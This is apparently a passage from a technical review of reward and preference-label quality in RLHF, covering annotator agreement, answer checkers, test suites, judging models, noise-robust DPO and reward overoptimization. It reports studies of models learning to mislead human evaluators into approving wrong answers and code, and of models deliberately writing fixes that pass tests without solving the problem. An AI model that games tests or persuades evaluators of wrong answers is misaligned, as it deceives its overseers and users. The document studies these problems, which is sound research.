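Two annotators can disagree without either being wrong. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if each annotator prefers the stronger answer 73% of the time, two annotators pick the same answer only 61% of the time.

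Near-ties account for many disagreements. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared trained expert annotators with members of the public on 209 pairs of answers, allowing ties. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the rest, only one group called a tie. If annotators had to pick a winner, they would choose at random on many of these ties.

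Annotators may also disagree without either being wrong, because one prefers the safer answer and the other the more useful one. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety.

It is therefore risky to count every departure from an expert's choice as a mistake. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) does this when it cites a noise rate of 19% to 37% for crowdworkers, some of which may reflect differences in taste.

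Where a question does have one right answer out of two, agreement limits how accurate the raters can be. Call their accuracies $a$ and $b$, and their rate of agreement $g$. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least $1-g$. This gives

$$\frac{a+b}{2} \le \frac{1+g}{2}, \qquad |a-b| \le 1-g$$

If two raters agree 72.6% of the time, as in InstructGPT, their average accuracy can't exceed 86.3%. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed 63% of the time, which limits their average accuracy to 81.5%. Agreement limits each rater's own accuracy only loosely. If the researchers were right 80% of the time, the crowdworkers could be right anywhere from 43% to 83% of the time.

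High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because two raters with the same misconception can agree perfectly. We can get a tighter estimate of accuracy by assuming that both raters are equally accurate, do at least as well as chance, and make independent mistakes. Their agreement rate $g$ and accuracy $a$ are then related by $g = a^2 + (1-a)^2$. Under these assumptions, accuracy is about 84% for InstructGPT's training annotators and 75% for the raters in Anthropic's comparison.

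The summary project's data allow a rough check of whether evaluators' mistakes are independent. On one part of the data, single annotators agreed with researchers 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three annotators agreed with them 77% of the time. If annotators and researchers were equally accurate and made mistakes independently, the expected figure for the majority would be 78%. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from independent mistakes, which collecting more labels can average out. The check cannot detect mistakes that researchers and annotators share.

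### People who judge under time limits

Measuring evaluators' errors directly requires knowing the right answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) used two tasks for which the right answers were known. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

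The readers and students judged outputs from models with 7 billion parameters, before and after RL. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained against two reward models, one learned from general chat preferences and one from judgements of similar arguments. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest unit tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

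| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RL | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, so most of the extra approval went to wrong outputs. The readers did little better than chance even before RL, and worse than chance after RL with the task-specific reward model. The students spent slightly longer on programs written after RL, so less effort doesn't explain their decline. Those programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the students wrote.

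The programming results also show why agreement between evaluators is a poor measure of their accuracy. Two evaluators' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with true correctness. If their mistakes had been independent, their verdicts would have correlated with each other at about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. They must have missed many of the same bugs, probably because they relied on similar simple tests.

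Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute what caused the decline. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the training code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models did not receive the passages at all. A policy trained this way can learn to write convincing answers but not to answer correctly.

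A rerun of the setting with the general reward model used full passages, a newer base model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RL. With the missing text problem restored and the newer model kept, accuracy hardly improved but did not fall. The rerun did not include the human study or the other two settings.

This criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF misleads people to the extent Wen and colleagues measured. The evaluators still made real mistakes, and the figures from before RL depend least on the disputed training. Before RL, readers given three minutes and a written argument accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers.

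### Answer checkers that reject right answers

Programs that compare an answer with a key make mistakes mainly because of notation, and are unaffected by fatigue or a confident tone. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used checkers on answers to questions from four mathematics datasets. GPT-4o judged whether each answer matched the key, and its judgments agreed closely with those of people on a sample of 1,000.

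More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct. However, they rejected 14% of a strong reasoning model's correct answers on average, and 22% on the hardest dataset. On general science questions, they rejected over 40% of correct answers. The checkers made this error more often with stronger models, partly because those models solved problems with complicated answers that weaker models never got right.

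An automatic checker's error rate also depends on its configuration. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an audit that rewrote reference answers in mathematically equivalent forms. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites. A developer may therefore change the reward more by changing the checker's configuration than by cleaning the data.

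Reported error rates for checkers can look inconsistent because they use different denominators. *TinyV* (2025) examined answers that a rule-based checker had rejected and traced most of the false negatives (correct answers marked wrong) to differences in language, formatting and notation. Gupta and Joshi report that 38.5% of the 226,000 rejected answers were correct, whereas Huang and colleagues' 14% is the share of correct answers that were rejected.

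As a policy improves, right answers can make up a larger share of what a checker rejects, even if its false negative rate (the share of right answers it rejects) stays the same. Suppose a checker rejects 14% of right answers and all wrong ones. If 700 of 1,000 answers are right, it rejects 398, of which 98 (25%) are right. If 950 are right, it rejects 183, of which 133 (73%) are right.

These measurements take the key as correct, although keys also contain mistakes, as in the BIRD set of database questions.

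### Test suites that accept wrong code and reject right code

SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real software project and a description of a problem, then runs tests on the model's fix. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had language models write fixes that would pass the tests without solving the problem, then ran each passing fix and the reference fix to see whether they behaved differently. The table gives the share of 49 tasks whose tests accepted at least one such fix. The last column counts only differences on inputs that the problem description mentions.

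| Model writing the false fixes | Any difference | Difference on a described input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing part of the reference fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The first version of this audit, from June 2026, found that 25% to 28.5% of tasks accepted a wrong solution. Rajan has since corrected it, but other papers still quote that range. On three of the 14 SWE-bench tasks first counted as faulty, the only "wrong" fixes that passed were actually the correct fix. In R2E-Gym, a collection of coding tasks for RL, the corrected count is two to four of 16.

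A test suite's measured error rate depends partly on the attacker, since a stronger attacker finds more wrong fixes that pass. The rates also count tasks rather than answers, so a task whose tests accept one contrived fix counts as flawed even if they reject every other wrong fix.

Models that aren't gaming the tests produce fewer false passes. Rajan examined the demonstrations used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. Its developers had kept these demonstrations because they passed the tests. Of 873 fixes that differed from the reference text, 19.4% behaved differently on a described input. A reviewing model judged 6.9% to be wrong, compared with 5.4% in a second training set, and considered most of the other differences harmless, such as a change in ordering. Faulty tests had therefore let faulty demonstrations into the SFT data.

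Tests can also be too strict, for example by requiring a detail that isn't in the problem description. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, another training collection. Two models flagged suspicious tests, then wrote fixes that followed the description but differed from the reference in the suspicious detail. The audit found that the tests rejected a correct fix on 1,091 tasks (48%), and both models confirmed 963 of these cases. A model may still often pass such a task if it happens to choose the same detail as the reference.

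Flawed benchmark tasks can be repaired, but the work is slow. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes an overhaul of 731 tasks, in which one automated audit flagged 387 for revision by engineers. According to Rajan, engineers spent 404 hours repairing or retiring 480 tasks, or about 50 minutes each. Rajan then tried to get a wrong fix accepted on 100 of the remaining tasks and succeeded on 23.

Having a model write the missing tests is cheaper, but 61.9% of the new tests in Rajan's experiment failed on the reference fix. Adding such tests without checking them can replace false positives with false negatives, because correct fixes can fail the new tests.

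### Judging models

Judging models can assess answers in any wording, with or without an answer key. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison of a judging model and a rule-based checker on 500 competition problems. The checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. The judging model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Youden's index, which is 1 minus the sum of these two error rates, was therefore about 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the judging model.

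Open-ended questions often have no single correct answer, so researchers measure how well evaluators agree with people. In *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, individual annotators matched the others' preferences 67.0% of the time, and the best automatic judge matched annotators' preferences 69.4% of the time. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) found a larger gap. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.583 against the average crowdworker rating, while individual crowdworkers scored 0.320 against the average of the others.

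Such results show that a judging model can take the place of one more annotator, but not that its judgments are correct, because it may have learned the annotators' mistakes along with their preferences. Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. In a study cited by Gupta and Joshi, nine leading models made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes.

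Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, studied what makes an answer hard to judge. They had 15 models answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, then had each model judge all the answers without an answer key. Judges recognised right answers more reliably on easy questions. Their ability to catch wrong answers depended mainly on which model had written them, and they missed more errors from stronger models. A strong model's wrong answers probably contain fewer of the contradictions and obvious slips that make a weak model's errors easy to spot.

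Zhou and colleagues found that a stronger judge didn't always help. On some hard questions, and when strong models wrote the answers, GPT-4o improved answer selection barely more than a small open model did.

To estimate a model's performance, a developer can collect many cheap verdicts from a judge and use a few true labels to correct the judge's bias. Dorner and colleagues proved in 2024 that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it assesses, this method can at most halve the number of true labels needed, according to the summary in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026).

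For example, suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and a judge grades 900 of the 1,000 correctly. In the most helpful case, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers but also 100 right ones, so half of its rejections are mistaken. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels, the standard correction multiplies the number of true labels needed by $1-\rho^2$. Here $\rho^2$ is 0.44, so even in this case the developer needs about 560 true labels, instead of the 1,000 needed without the judge.

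The limit applies most strongly to the newest models, for which no better judge exists. It doesn't apply when the evaluator has information the model lacks, such as an answer key or the output of a running program.

### Why error rates can change during training

Nearly all these error rates come from fixed collections of answers, as do the benchmarks for reward models, but RL changes the answers being judged. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, the share of wrong answers a judging model rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them became stronger. At 17%, Youden's index is positive only if the judge accepts more than 83% of right answers, so relying on the same judge alone could go from helpful to harmful as the answering model improves.

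An audit can easily miss rare evaluator errors. If an evaluator wrongly accepts a type of answer that makes up one in 1,000 of a model's outputs, an audit of 500 outputs has a 61% chance of including no such answers. A training run with 64 rollouts on each of 10,000 questions would produce about 640 of them, even before RL made them more common.

Rajan's figures suggest how widely evaluator error can vary for code. Wrong fixes made up a few percent of ordinary passing attempts, but a model told to find a wrong fix that passed succeeded on more than half the tasks. A policy in training isn't told to cheat and usually can't see the reference fix, but it makes many more attempts and is rewarded for any that pass.

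A higher score on a fixed test set doesn't guarantee a better reward. Huang and colleagues found that some judging models became easier to exploit during RL after being fine-tuned to recognise right answers more accurately. In their tests, judges that wrote out their reasoning also accepted empty or garbled answers more often than judges that gave only a verdict.

Measuring accuracy during the run solves part of the problem. Plesner and colleagues did this by running the unit tests alongside two judging models. However, each judge was assessing answers from a policy it had helped train, so the figures don't show which judge would do better on the same answers. A fair comparison would have both judges assess both policies' answers at several points in training.

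## Experiments on the number and accuracy of preference labels

The harm that wrong preference labels do to reward models and DPO depends on the pattern of the errors. A moderate number of scattered errors does little harm, but even a few errors can do serious damage if they follow a rule. In the largest open experiment, adding millions of unchecked labels barely helped, while checking them helped a lot.

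### Labels flipped at random

Gao and colleagues ran experiments in which they knew the correct labels. They fine-tuned one small T5 model to summarise Reddit posts and another to reply in conversations, then sampled pairs of answers from each. A larger model trained on human preferences, the "gold" reward model, labelled the better answer in each pair. The researchers flipped up to half of these labels, trained the small models with DPO, and used the gold reward model to compare the new answers with those from before DPO.

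When fewer than 30% of the labels were flipped, flipping another 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half of the comparisons with 45% of the labels flipped, but fewer than half with 50% flipped, where the labels carry no information. The gold reward model both set the correct labels and judged the results, so these win rates show how well DPO recovered that model's preferences, not those of people.

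Training still works despite so much noise because random flips weaken the preferences in the data without reversing them. Flipping a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels multiplies the amount by which the better answer's win rate exceeds 50% by $1-2\varepsilon$, as with inverted scores in RL. In the Bradley-Terry model, a strength gap of 3 looks like a gap of 1.2 at 20% flips and 0.4 at 40%. Smaller gaps take more labels to distinguish from chance.

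*Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) analyzes a version of DPO that corrects for flipped labels. For a simplified policy, this version needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels to guarantee the same result as DPO with clean data, where $\varepsilon$ is the probability that a label is flipped. The table applies this factor to a set of 10,000 labels.

| Flipped labels | Noisy labels needed to replace one clean label | Clean labels that 10,000 noisy ones are worth |
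| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 6,400 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 3,600 |
| 30% | 6.3 | 1,600 |
| 40% | 25 | 400 |
| 45% | 100 | 100 |

Raising the share of flipped labels from 10% to 20% reduces the dataset's value by 44%, and raising it from 30% to 40% reduces it by 75%. This fits the steepening losses that Gao and colleagues measured. The formula behind these figures comes from a worst-case guarantee, so the actual reduction may be smaller.

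Annotators often disagree over near-ties, so Gao and colleagues also tested two kinds of noise that mostly affect close pairs. At the same error rate, these did about as much harm as random flips. With these kinds of noise, removing the pairs with similar gold scores improved the results at every noise level, even though it discarded more than half of the data. Filtering didn't help with random flips, which are just as common among clear-cut pairs. Very strict filtering made the results worse because it left too few labels. A developer has no gold scores and would have to estimate which pairs are close.

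Gao and colleagues also tried constraining the training more. A stronger KL penalty generally didn't help, and more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) made the results significantly worse.

Reward models also lose accuracy as labels get noisier, but how much they lose depends on the training method. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, used existing reward models as simulated annotators and varied their error rate from 5% to 38%, with 40,000 labels at each rate. They compared the usual Bradley-Terry reward model with a classifier that predicts from a single answer whether it won its comparison. They tested each reward model by using it to pick the best of 500 answers.

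The Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but the classifiers were more robust to higher error rates. With annotator reliability held constant, the classifiers also did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 labels. Real annotators probably mislabel more than 10% of cases, so Bradley-Terry, the standard method, may not be the best choice for ordinary human labels. However, Sun and colleagues trained only small models on fixed numerical summaries of the answers, so a full-sized reward model might behave differently.

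### Losses that correct for flips

If a developer knows how often labels are flipped, the training loss can allow for it. Let $\ell$ be the DPO loss on a label as given, and $\ell'$ the loss with the two answers swapped. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' robust version, rDPO, uses

$$L_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell - \varepsilon\,\ell'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

This loss, averaged over random flips, equals the ordinary DPO loss on the correct label. An older method, conservative DPO, adds $\varepsilon\,\ell'$ instead of subtracting it, which makes the model less confident in every label but doesn't remove the bias.

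Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested these losses by training GPT-2 to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, with a maximum of 1. They used 10,000 pairs with a clear difference in sentiment and flipped 40% of the labels. They also applied the same corrections to a reward model and trained a policy against it with PPO.

| Loss | DPO | Reward model and PPO |
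| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Standard, 40% flipped | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Conservative, 40% flipped | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Robust, 40% flipped | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The robust loss recovered all of the lost reward with DPO and most of it with PPO. However, positive sentiment is an easy feature to learn, and the noise added to the labels matched the method's assumptions exactly. rDPO assumes that every label has the same chance of being wrong, that this chance is below one half, and that the developer knows this error rate. In practice, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues choose the rate by cross-validation, trying several values and testing each on held-out data.

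The assumption that every label is equally likely to be wrong is the most doubtful. Suppose annotators always prefer the shorter answer, so they mislabel the 20% of pairs in which the longer answer is better. The overall error rate is 20%, but it is 100% for those pairs and zero for the rest. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.2 can't fix this, because every label for those pairs is still wrong. rDPO makes the problem slightly worse, because it pushes the model towards the labelled preference more strongly than DPO does on every pair, including the mislabelled ones.

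### Flips that follow a rule

*Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) compares flipping preference labels at random with flipping them based on answer length, which taught the model to prefer shorter answers. Cho and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's public preference data. The table shows how often the trained model ranked test pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Dr. DPO is an earlier method designed for noisy labels, and GAPO is the method the paper proposes.

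| Labels flipped | DPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr. DPO, random | Dr. DPO, by length | GAPO, random | GAPO, by length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.2% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 65.4% | 62.1% | 65.6% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 64.2% | 49.2% | 64.9% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% | 62.7% | 48.3% | 62.8% | 56.6% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% | 58.8% | 44.9% | 59.8% | 52.0% |

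With DPO, flipping 10% of the labels by length did more harm than flipping 40% at random. The DPO scores don't fall steadily as the flip rate rises, so they probably vary by a few points between runs, but the gap between 62.3% and 51.7% is too large for that variation to explain. Gao and colleagues concluded that the rate of noise matters and its type doesn't. This holds for the types they tested, but none of those favoured a recognisable kind of answer.

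Dr. DPO did well with random flips but fell below chance when at least 20% of the labels were flipped based on length. This may be because such methods trust labels that agree with what the model has already learned. A rule about length is easy to learn, and once the model has learned it, these methods may mistake correct labels for errors.

At each step, GAPO changes the model slightly in the direction that most weakens its preferences across the current batch, then gives less weight to the pairs whose preferences weaken most. It doesn't try to estimate which labels are wrong. In a test with 20% random flips, 30% of the pairs with the lowest weights had flipped labels, compared with 17% of those with the highest, so most of the lowest-weighted pairs were correctly labelled.

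A method can score better on noisy data without being less sensitive to noise. Cho and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B with GAPO and with SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses no reference model. They measured the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction-following that adjusts for answer length. GAPO's win rate fell from 35.7% without planted flips to 27.8% with 20% random flips, and SimPO's fell from 32.1% to 25.1%. GAPO scored higher in both cases but lost about as much to the noise as SimPO did.

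### Curating 40 million pairs

Public preference data has grown much faster than anyone can check it. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources for *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Over 99% of the pairs contained text written by language models. The team selected 26 million pairs and used them to train eight reward models with up to 8 billion parameters each.

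Liu and colleagues suspected that poor data was limiting open reward models. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, a standard test, 16 used the same base model or very similar training data. RewardBench scores had risen from about 80 to over 90, but the models had not consistently improved on newer tests. Several groups had changed the loss function of one popular 27-billion-parameter reward model, and every variant scored lower on average than the original.

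The first of the two curation stages began with 80,000 seed pairs and ran for eight rounds, covering fewer than a million pairs in total. In each round, human annotators labelled some pairs under a strict protocol, and language models labelled more. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on the machine labels and tested it on the human ones. They then searched the unlabelled pool for pairs similar to those the reward model had got wrong or had got right with low confidence, and added at most eight for each. A group of language models labelled the new pairs after seeing similar examples with human labels.

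The second stage used no new human work. The language models chose a new label for a pair only when the best reward model from the first stage disagreed with the existing one. Liu and colleagues also trained a separate reward model only on human-checked labels. They kept pairs whose original label agreed with this model and with either the language models or the best reward model.

In experiments on an early version of the dataset, which had 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the seed data didn't produce a better reward model than the seed data alone. With curated data, the scores kept rising as the dataset grew. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 pairs, or 1.8% of this version, beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

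The next table compares three reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B. The older model comes from the same group's previous release. The model in the last column was also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed.

| Test | Older model | 26 million curated pairs | With reversed pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench | 93.1 | 96.4 | 97.8 |
| Human preferences (PPE) | 62.2 | 77.3 | 79.8 |
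| Correctness (PPE) | 62.5 | 83.4 | 87.2 |
| Better content against better style (RM-Bench, hard) | 49.3 | 86.5 | 93.5 |
| Average of seven benchmarks | 69.1 | 85.8 | 88.6 |

On the hard part of RM-Bench, the wrong answer has the more attractive style. The older model did no better than chance there, which suggests that it had learned a rule about style from its data. The improvement there after curation therefore matters more than the small gain on RewardBench. The base model also matters, since Qwen3-8B averaged only 79.3 when trained on the same 26 million pairs.

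Surprisingly, reversed labels help even though they come from pairs that the pipeline had rejected. Many of the rejected labels must have been wrong, and reversing a wrong label makes it correct. Liu and colleagues didn't check the rejected pairs thoroughly, and they warn that some may have been correct or useful.

More data may not help equally with all kinds of preference. According to Liu and colleagues, WorldPM, another 2025 project, found that reward models improved with scale on objective preferences but not on subjective ones. Results from the uncurated part of the Skywork experiment are partly consistent with this. But the curated data raised the score on human preferences by 15 points, so reward models can improve on subjective preferences too. The gain on correctness was larger, at 21 points, and about three quarters of the Skywork pairs were objective.

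All these scores come from fixed pairs of answers, so they don't show how well the reward models would hold up during RL.

### Human and AI labels

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses labels from a judging model, which are cheaper than human labels and can have similar error rates. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, Gao and colleagues list error rates of 15% to 34% for AI labels, close to the range they cite for crowdworkers.

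In the Skywork experiments, however, most of the improvement came from human work. Liu and colleagues compared several ways of curating the data in a single round. Filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human curation raised it by 2.3. In a second test, they varied the resources available to the annotators.

| Human curation | Average score |
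| --- | --- |
| None (seed data only) | 71.0 |
| Annotators see only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| They also see notes on what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| They also use search engines, run code and consult language models | 74.2 |

The same annotators gained 0.4 points without help and 3.2 with it. Before the test, reward models trained on the three subsets of data had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the unaided annotators may not have helped at all. Language models wrote the notes and were among the tools, so the benefit came from people checking answers with the help of machines, not from human opinion alone. Labels made this way presumably take longer and cost more, which the scores don't reflect.

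Rates of agreement with human judgements support the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues found that language models alone reached 75% agreement on objective questions and 63% on subjective ones. Unaided annotators reached 81% and 76%, and the full method, which combined human and machine labels, reached 93% and 84%. The human advantage over language models was larger on subjective questions.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people need to label only the pairs that are difficult for a model. The researchers had GPT-4o label two public datasets, Anthropic's conversations and the Reddit summaries, and trained a reward model on those labels. If the reward model then gave a much higher score to the response that GPT-4o had labeled as worse, the label was probably wrong.

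They automatically reversed the labels with the strongest disagreement and replaced the next most suspicious ones with human labels. They then trained a new reward model on the GPT-4o labels that seemed reliable and the human labels, which they repeated several times to give them more weight. After several rounds on a quarter of the data, they used the last reward model to label the whole dataset for DPO. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the resulting model's answers to the pre-DPO model's.

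| Source of the labels | Conversations | Summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% human labels chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% human labels on suspicious pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

For summaries, GPT-4o's labels were almost as good as human ones. For conversations, training on GPT-4o's labels brought no improvement, so human labels helped much more. Having humans label a few well-chosen examples worked better than having them label every example. Xu and colleagues think this is because their method leaves out noisy and biased labels, which a fully human dataset keeps.

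The method needed human labels. Without any, five rounds of self-correction left the reward model's accuracy at about 75% on both datasets, compared with 88% and 84% for the full method. Adding human labels wasn't enough by itself, since accuracy stayed at about 76% when Xu and colleagues neither repeated them nor left out doubtful GPT-4o labels.

The best version, after relabelling the whole dataset, reached nearly 92% on the conversations. That is suspiciously high because Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers who judged such conversations only about 63% of the time. The human labels in this experiment were probably more consistent than a developer would normally get, so a few of them would help more than usual. The AI labels in both projects came from models released by 2025, and stronger judges may since have narrowed the gap.

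### More labels, better labels or different ones

If errors are random, the formula from *Provably Robust DPO* gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy is worth. Halving the error rate from 30% to 15% makes 10,000 labels as useful as 4,900 error-free ones instead of 1,600. A developer would need about 31,000 labels with 30% errors to get the same benefit, so the more accurate labels are the better purchase if each costs less than three times as much. Halving the error rate from 10% to 5% makes a dataset only 27% more valuable, so at that point buying more labels usually makes more sense.

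The formula also suggests that voting is a poor way to improve accuracy. If three annotators label the same pair and each is wrong 30% of the time, the majority is wrong about 22% of the time. With 10,000 labels, a developer could label 3,333 pairs this way, which would be worth about 1,080 clean labels. Labeling 10,000 different pairs once each would be worth 1,600. Voting makes more sense when new pairs are scarce, or for a test set.

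Neither more labels nor voting corrects errors that follow a rule the annotators share, such as a preference for short answers. To correct these errors, the developer needs labels from a different process, such as one in which annotators check facts and run code, or extra pairs in which the rule favors the wrong answer.

Choosing pairs of answers that differ more in quality can also make the same annotators more accurate. In a calculation by Sun and colleagues, annotators label 67% of pairs correctly when the answers differ little in quality. Doubling the spread in quality raises this to 78%, as would doubling the annotators' ability to notice differences. One way to increase the spread is to compare answers to different prompts. In their experiments, this produced better reward models than comparing answers to the same prompt, especially when answers to the same prompt were similar. However,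 their annotators were reward models, which can score any answer on one scale. People may find it much harder to compare answers to different prompts, such as a recipe and a piece of code.

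## Experiments that train against imperfect reward models and judges

Several groups have optimised answers against imperfect evaluators and then graded the results with a stronger one, to see what fixed accuracy tests miss. They found that extra preference labels raise the attainable quality only slowly. Very weak evaluators can do harm, but among reasonably good ones, training against the evaluator with the higher benchmark score often doesn't produce a better policy.

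### A gold model in place of people

Tracking true quality throughout a training run would take a very large number of human labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this by treating the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as better. The researchers used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

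They did this using RL with PPO and no KL penalty, and using best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, samples $n$ answers from it, and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This selection also shifts the distribution of answers, by a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$.

If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score closely followed

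$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the early improvement and $\beta$ describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Both can depend on the size of the proxy and the number of labels. In each case the gold score rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising.

Suppose that $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-$n$. The gold score peaks at $d = 2$, with a gain of 1, which takes about 150 samples per answer. By $d = 4$, the gain has fallen to zero. Halving $\beta$ doubles the peak gain to 2 but moves the peak to $d = 4$, which would take about 24 million samples per answer. A better proxy therefore raises the maximum gain, but a developer who still stops at $d = 2$ gets only part of the benefit.

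Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The RL formula can't be right at the very start of training, because its slope there is infinite.

Larger proxies and more labels both gave higher peaks. With fewer than about 2,000 labels, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same labels four times instead of once brought no improvement, but one pass over four times as many labels did much better, so the extra labels themselves helped, not just the extra training steps.

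Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, regardless of the size of the KL penalty. The penalty made the policy stop moving sooner, much as ending the run early would have done. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Ordinary noise can't explain the fall in gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed and equally variable. Choosing answers by proxy score then raises the gold score by half a point, on average, for every point of proxy score, so the gold score rises more slowly but never falls. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise has a different distribution or there is some other kind of error. One possibility is that the proxy systematically overrates a certain kind of answer, as in the three-answer example from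 the theory.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the RL formula to DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold scores. The formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A correction for answer length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but didn't prevent overoptimization, and may have made it worse.

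### Labels and the KL budget in one formula

Gao and colleagues varied the number of labels but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the attainable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If $K$ is smaller, adding labels does not help until the policy is allowed to move further. If $\log M$ is smaller, moving the policy further does not improve true quality and, with a real proxy, can reduce it.

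The theory treats training as a selection problem. Every possible answer has a true reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. The expected gain $\Delta$ over a policy that knows nothing about the rewards then satisfies

$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

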